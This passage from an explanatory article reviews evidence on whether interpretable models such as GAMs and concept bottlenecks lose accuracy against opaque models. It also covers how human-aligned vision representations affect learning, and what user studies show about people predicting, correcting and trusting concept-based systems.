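GAMs later came closer. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) compared nine kinds of GAM with random forests and XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The ten datasets had between 500 and 250,000 rows and covered health care, criminal justice, finance and retail. XGBoost and two versions of the explainable boosting machine, a GAM that builds its curves from small trees, performed best on average. The four best GAMs differed by less than 0.2 per cent in AUC, a measure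 of ranking accuracy.

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) studied machine learning for public policy and found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. It also found that the supposedly interpretable models were no easier to explain than the others, which makes the lack of a trade-off less reassuring.

Tuning can decide such comparisons, because researchers may put more effort into tuning the method they prefer. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) tuned every method extensively. They compared seven GAMs with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off on tabular data. This is good evidence against the shape of DARPA's chart, though a readable model may still do worse than the best opaque one on some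 datasets.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), a systematic review, covers far more data but gives a less direct answer. It collected results on 430 datasets from 143 papers and found no statistically significant average difference between the two kinds of model on any of three common measures. But this doesn't prove that they perform equally well, and an average can hide large differences in both directions. Neural networks are also a fairly weak baseline for tabular data, and the review cites studies in which decision-tree methods outperformed them.

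The opaque models used for comparison have since changed too. *OmniTabBench* (2026) includes TabPFN, a network pretrained on large amounts of synthetic data, among the models at or near the state of the art. A GAM that matched the performance of a random forest in 2020 might not match that of TabPFN.

Choosing a readable model can be difficult as well. On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a number, Billa and colleagues found that explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, usually did best. On the other 79, where the task was to choose between two classes, no method was consistently ahead, and a dataset's characteristics didn't reliably predict which would do best. They compared readable methods only with one another, so their results don't measure how much readability lowers performance.

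### Why tables say little about images, language and planning

The columns of a table are already human concepts. Someone chose to record age and blood pressure, and both the GAM and the opaque model receive those values, so in the notation above both predict from C. Comparing them therefore measures how much performance is lost by combining named concepts in a readable way, but not how much is lost by leaving out everything without a name. If the hospital's table has no column for the bone texture, neither model can use it, and the two may perform equally well without it.

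An image classifier starts from pixels. A GAM fitted to pixels would need a curve for each one, but the brightness of a single pixel is almost no help in telling whether the picture contains a bird. Some part of the system must first turn the pixels into concepts, and that step can lose information. The matched comparison on ImageNet, where a bottleneck was 4 points less accurate, measures that loss more directly.

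In language, a word's effect depends on the surrounding words and their order, so a separate curve for each word wouldn't work either. Guide Labs' concept layer avoids the problem by also passing on unnamed information. In planning, an action's value can depend on a long sequence of later choices. A table of named facts about a chess position might leave out what makes a move such as AlphaZero's queen retreat good.

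### Networks that judge similarity as people do

Researchers have examined the value of human concepts in vision by measuring representational alignment, which is how closely a network's representations match people's judgments of which things are similar. One measure uses questions such as "Is the dog more like the wolf or the fish?" Researchers take the network's answer to be the animal whose activations are closer to the dog's.

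Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, started with a theory of how alignment affects learning from a teacher. The teacher describes a new object by answering questions about what it resembles. If the student would give a different answer to a fraction ε of the questions, each answer conveys this many useful bits:

1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

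When the student and teacher disagree 10 per cent of the time, an answer conveys 0.53 bits, so the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as with perfect agreement. At 30 per cent disagreement it needs about 8.4 times as many, and at 50 per cent the answers are useless. But at 90 per cent it needs 1.9 times as many, the same as at 10 per cent, because it can reverse every answer. The theory therefore predicts a U-shape, in which networks with medium alignment learn worst.

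To test this, they compared 491 vision networks with more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They measured few-shot learning, here the ability to learn new categories from 1 to 80 labelled examples of each. The most aligned networks did best, and those with medium alignment tended to do worse than those with low alignment. The same pattern appeared on three sets of difficult images. ImageNet-A contains ordinary photographs that networks tend to misclassify, ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and statues, and ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings. The table shows the average percentage that each group of five networks classified correctly.

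| Alignment with people | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 59.9 | 61.6 | 48.1 |
| Closest to average | 10.3 | 39.2 | 26.9 |
| Lowest | 30.9 | 51.3 | 38.1 |

The networks also differed in size, design and training, which may partly explain these differences. Across all 491 networks, after adjusting for accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, alignment had correlations of only 0.11 to 0.24 with accuracy on the difficult images, accounting for between 1 and 6 per cent of the variation. It predicted learning from a single example better, accounting for about 20 per cent of the variation.

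The experiment also does not quite test the theory. The theory puts the bottom of the U at 50 per cent agreement with people, but Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how far each network's alignment was from the average network's, and that average may not correspond to 50 per cent agreement. Part of the U may also reflect differences between families of networks, since the BEiT family had very low alignment but learned well from few examples.

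*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) provides stronger evidence because the researchers changed the alignment of existing networks. They first adjusted one network's representations to match people's choices of the odd one out of three images. They then used this "teacher" network to label many more groups of images, and trained other networks to reproduce those labels. A penalty kept each network's weights close to their original values, so that it would retain most of what it had already learned.

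The training mainly corrected broad distinctions. Before training, one network represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background. Afterwards, it represented them as similar to other animals. On a new test of broad categories, the networks matched the majority human answer between 36 and 57 per cent of the time before training and between 66 and 69 per cent afterwards. Individual people matched it 62 per cent of the time.

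Performance on other tasks usually improved too. When the networks had to learn categories from one example each, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose for every network, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Each network was compared with itself before and after alignment, so differences in design can't explain the gains, but this comparison alone doesn't rule out a benefit from the extra training.

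These gains are consistent with the argument that named concepts can leave something out, because Muttenthaler and colleagues never forced their networks to predict from named concepts alone. The aligned networks still represent each image as a long list of unnamed numbers and can keep any other information that helps. Human similarity judgements gave the networks something useful to learn from, but a strict bottleneck would also take information away.

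The tests also favoured human concepts because people had defined the categories, such as pet breeds and scene types. In the few-shot experiments, the link with alignment was weaker for pictures of clothing than for ordinary photographs, and weaker still for handwritten digits, which least resembled the images used to measure alignment. Sucholutsky and Griffiths expect human representations to be less useful for problems such as protein folding and drug design. They argue that developers working on such problems should aim to match the laws that govern the system instead of how people think about it.

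## Do people understand and correct such systems better?

Developers who give up some performance for readable concepts expect users to benefit. A doctor using the knee network might get better at predicting its grades, noticing its mistakes, correcting the concepts behind those mistakes, or trusting it only as much as its accuracy justifies. Researchers need to measure these four outcomes separately because a design can improve one and worsen another.

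### Predicting the output and noticing mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a model that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results.

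Everyone saw the same apartments and the same eight features of each one. Everyone who had a model also saw the same predicted prices, and only the presentation of the model varied. Some had a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used all eight. About half of those with each model could see the numbers it used, such as $350,000 for every bathroom, while the rest saw only its predictions. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, with about 250 in each of these four groups and another 250 who had no model.

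After ten practice apartments, participants judged 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the numbers in the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with its numbers hidden. Participants would have done better to follow the model more closely, since it was more accurate than they were.

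The last two apartments tested whether people would notice a mistake. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's numbers stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. For the other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who could see the numbers made larger errors in estimating the sale price, and people with no model did better than those who had one.

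In the second experiment, 750 new participants saw prices a tenth as high, closer to those in the rest of the country, and the results were much the same. The other two experiments were designed to find out why visible numbers made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. When 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, visible numbers no longer had this effect. In the last experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible numbers again made people worse at correcting the model when they saw no warning, but made no significant difference when they saw one.

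Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. They also considered anchoring, in which people stick too closely to a figure they already have in mind. Someone who understood the model well would already have guessed its inflated price, and could then have anchored on that guess. But the problem remained in the last experiment, which left out the guessing step, so anchoring on the guess can't be the whole explanation.

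These experiments tested one simple model on non-experts, so the result may not hold for other systems or for experts. The visible numbers did help the researchers, who designed the unusual apartments after seeing how much weight the model gave to bathrooms. Readable models may therefore be more useful to someone looking for faults in advance than to someone making one decision after another.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging test of concept bottlenecks. In it, 363 people each judged whether ten emails were legitimate or fraudulent. Some had no help, and some saw only the answers of a network that had classified eight of the ten correctly. Others also saw whether the network had detected each of six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request", and some of these people could change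 which concepts were marked as detected.

People were right 76 per cent of the time without help, 81 per cent with the network's answer alone, and 83 per cent with the concepts, whether or not they could change them. The three groups with help didn't differ significantly. But on the emails that the network got wrong, people who saw concepts they couldn't change were right 68 per cent of the time, against 55 per cent for those who saw only its answer. The overall scores imply that both groups were right about 87 per cent of the time on the other emails. The concepts seem to have helped people reject bad advice without making them reject good advice. The evidence is fairly weak, since each person saw only two misclassified emails and the p-value was 0.047, just under the usual threshold.

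The two studies' results may differ because people can check a concept against the case in front of them. If the network labels an email "time pressure" when it has no deadline, the reader has a reason to doubt the network's answer. But people can't tell from an apartment's details whether $350,000 per bathroom is the right figure.

### How many concepts people can handle

Six concepts are easy to check, but most systems have many more. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues tested longer lists on 125 people recruited online in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022). Participants looked at photographs of scenes and marked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts were present. A program used their marks to score four types of scene, such as a bedroom, and the researchers counted how often the highest-scoring type matched the model's prediction. Another group saw example photographs that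 the model had assigned to each type instead of concepts.

| What people saw | Median time per photograph | Concepts present that people recognised | Model's output predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which correct marks would lead to the model's prediction. Someone who recognised every concept correctly would have scored 100 per cent, so people's mistakes about the concepts caused the shortfall of more than a third. People also did little better with the concepts than with the example photographs, which took less time. Individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 points, so the small differences in the last column mean little.

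Participants then chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation, knowing that longer explanations matched the model's predictions more often. Eighty-two per cent chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 per cent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a maximum of 32. They based that limit mainly on people's preferences, and it may be too high, since people already recognised a smaller share of the concepts with 16 than with 8.

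Many systems exceed this limit on concepts. The best-known bottleneck for identifying birds has 112, and other methods that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined use 660 or 1,197. People working at the speed of those given 32 concepts would need nearly three minutes per photograph to check 112. Some newer bottlenecks use only about five concepts per prediction, well within the limit.

Steerling-8B has 33,732 named concepts but uses at most 32 for each token. A 100-token answer could therefore use named concepts up to 3,200 times, with many repeats, in addition to the unnamed ones. Software can shorten the list by showing people only the concepts that contributed most. But a short list doesn't help someone notice that the model has missed a concept, because that concept won't be on it.

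### Whether people recognise the names

A short list is useful only if people understand the names on it. A language model wrote most of the names in Steerling-8B's list, and it could have given a plausible name to a group of texts that have nothing recognisable in common. Madsen and colleagues tested for this by finding the words most typical of each concept. They ranked each word w for a concept c by its lift:

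lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "ballot" were one word in 500 in passages about state elections but one in 50,000 overall, for example, its lift would be 100.

Nine people looked at these word lists for a sample of 100 concepts, without seeing the machine-written names. They named the concepts themselves and rated from 1 to 5 how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. The average rating was 3.52, while 55 per cent of ratings were 4 or 5 (recognisable) and 17 per cent were 1 or 2 (incoherent or noisy).

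Eight people then rated how well names fitted the word lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Across 1,025 ratings, machine-written names averaged 3.98 and names written by people averaged 3.50. Among the names of other concepts included as distractors, those with meanings similar to the right name were the most convincing, averaging 2.72. Distractors from nearby subjects in a library classification averaged 2.08.

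This is good evidence that the machine-written names usually make sense to people. It is weaker evidence that machines name concepts better than people do, because the language model saw 50 to 100 descriptive tags for each group of texts, while the people saw only the word list. The study also covered only 34 concepts, about one in 1,000 of the full list, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't validate every concept.

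The word lists came from passages labelled with each concept, not from Steerling-8B's activations. The study therefore tested the names in the training data, not whether the model uses its concepts as those names suggest. No one in the study used the model, so the results also don't show whether the names help people predict its output, notice its errors or make better decisions.

### When real people make the corrections

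Most tests of interventions assume that the new concept values are correct. For *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) collected values from 89 people recruited online. Each person described 28 features of each of two birds, which produced 4,984 answers. They could divide their confidence between several options, such as 70 per cent for a dagger-shaped beak and 30 per cent for a pointed one.

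On average, people gave unlikely options too little probability and likely ones too much, and their most common answers were 0 and 100 per cent. Some of the apparent errors may not be real, because the reference answers were averages for each species and a particular photograph can differ from the average. For example, even an expert can't be sure of the shape of a bird's tail if a branch hides it.

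Collins and colleagues then gave these answers to networks that identify birds through concepts. Some answers changed a wrong identification to the right one, while others did the reverse. Networks trained on uncertain labels did somewhat better with these answers. The test was harder than ordinary use, because about half of the photographs were ones that such networks usually misidentified. The participants never saw the networks' predictions, so the study doesn't show which concepts people would have chosen to correct.

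A correction is likely to help only if the person is more reliable than the network on that concept. If a network gets 90 per cent of its concept values right and a person gets 80 per cent right, letting the person replace all of them doubles the share of wrong values from 10 to 20 per cent. To improve the results, the person has to replace mainly the values that the network got wrong. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tries to address this by training the system to decide when to defer to experts who may be inaccurate.

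Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, let people correct a bottleneck while they worked with it. In one study, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. The network showed them 22 concepts and diagnosed 70 per cent of those images correctly. In the other study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a network that read the cards. Some had an accurate network and others had one that made more mistakes.

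Concepts made people's choices agree with the network's more often, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy. The effect on accuracy was similar whether or not people could change the concepts. With only 12 participants, the skin study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

Only 7 of the 12 dermatology participants and 23 of the 52 blackjack players who could change a concept did so. About two-thirds of the players' 243 changes were adjustments, such as trying several values for the same concept, rather than simple corrections. Most changes didn't affect the network's answer, which changed only 29 times in blackjack and 14 times out of 93 in the dermatology study.

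Bogani and colleagues found more benefit in a second study, in which 342 people distinguished two species of sparrow using concepts such as "striped chest". From both studies, they conclude that being able to change concepts can make people more accurate than seeing the network's answer alone. But this happened only when people found the task difficult, could easily identify the concepts and actually changed some of them. The sparrow task was designed to meet the first two conditions, since few people know the species but most can see whether a chest is striped. The third condition is harder to interpret, because people who chose to change concepts may have been more careful in general.

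Corrections may be most useful when people have information about the concepts that the system lacks. Furby and colleagues cite a document recommender whose accuracy rose by 20 to 47 per cent when people edited its concepts. Readers clearly have such information, because they know what they want to read.

### Trusting the system to the right degree

People trust a system to the right degree if they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Asking them how much they trust it doesn't measure this. In the first apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the two-feature model with visible numbers than in the eight-feature model with hidden ones, but they didn't follow it more closely. The difference in confidence was no longer significant in the second experiment. In the third, people who believed the predictions came from a human expert followed them about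 as closely as people who knew they came from a model.

Furby and colleagues measured trust by agreement with the network. They found that changing concepts often increased trust, but that it was sometimes misplaced. For example, a doctor who agreed with the skin network on every image would have been wrong about three of the ten.

Readable concepts can also reduce trust too much. Bogani and colleagues found signs that people trusted the network less when it detected concepts inaccurately. Losing trust is reasonable if the mistake affects the answer. But a network might wrongly report a striped chest and still name the right sparrow, and a user who lost confidence in it would then reject a correct answer.

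It is more informative to compare how people respond when the system is right and when it is wrong, as the email study did. Even participants who saw the network's concepts accepted about a third of its wrong answers.
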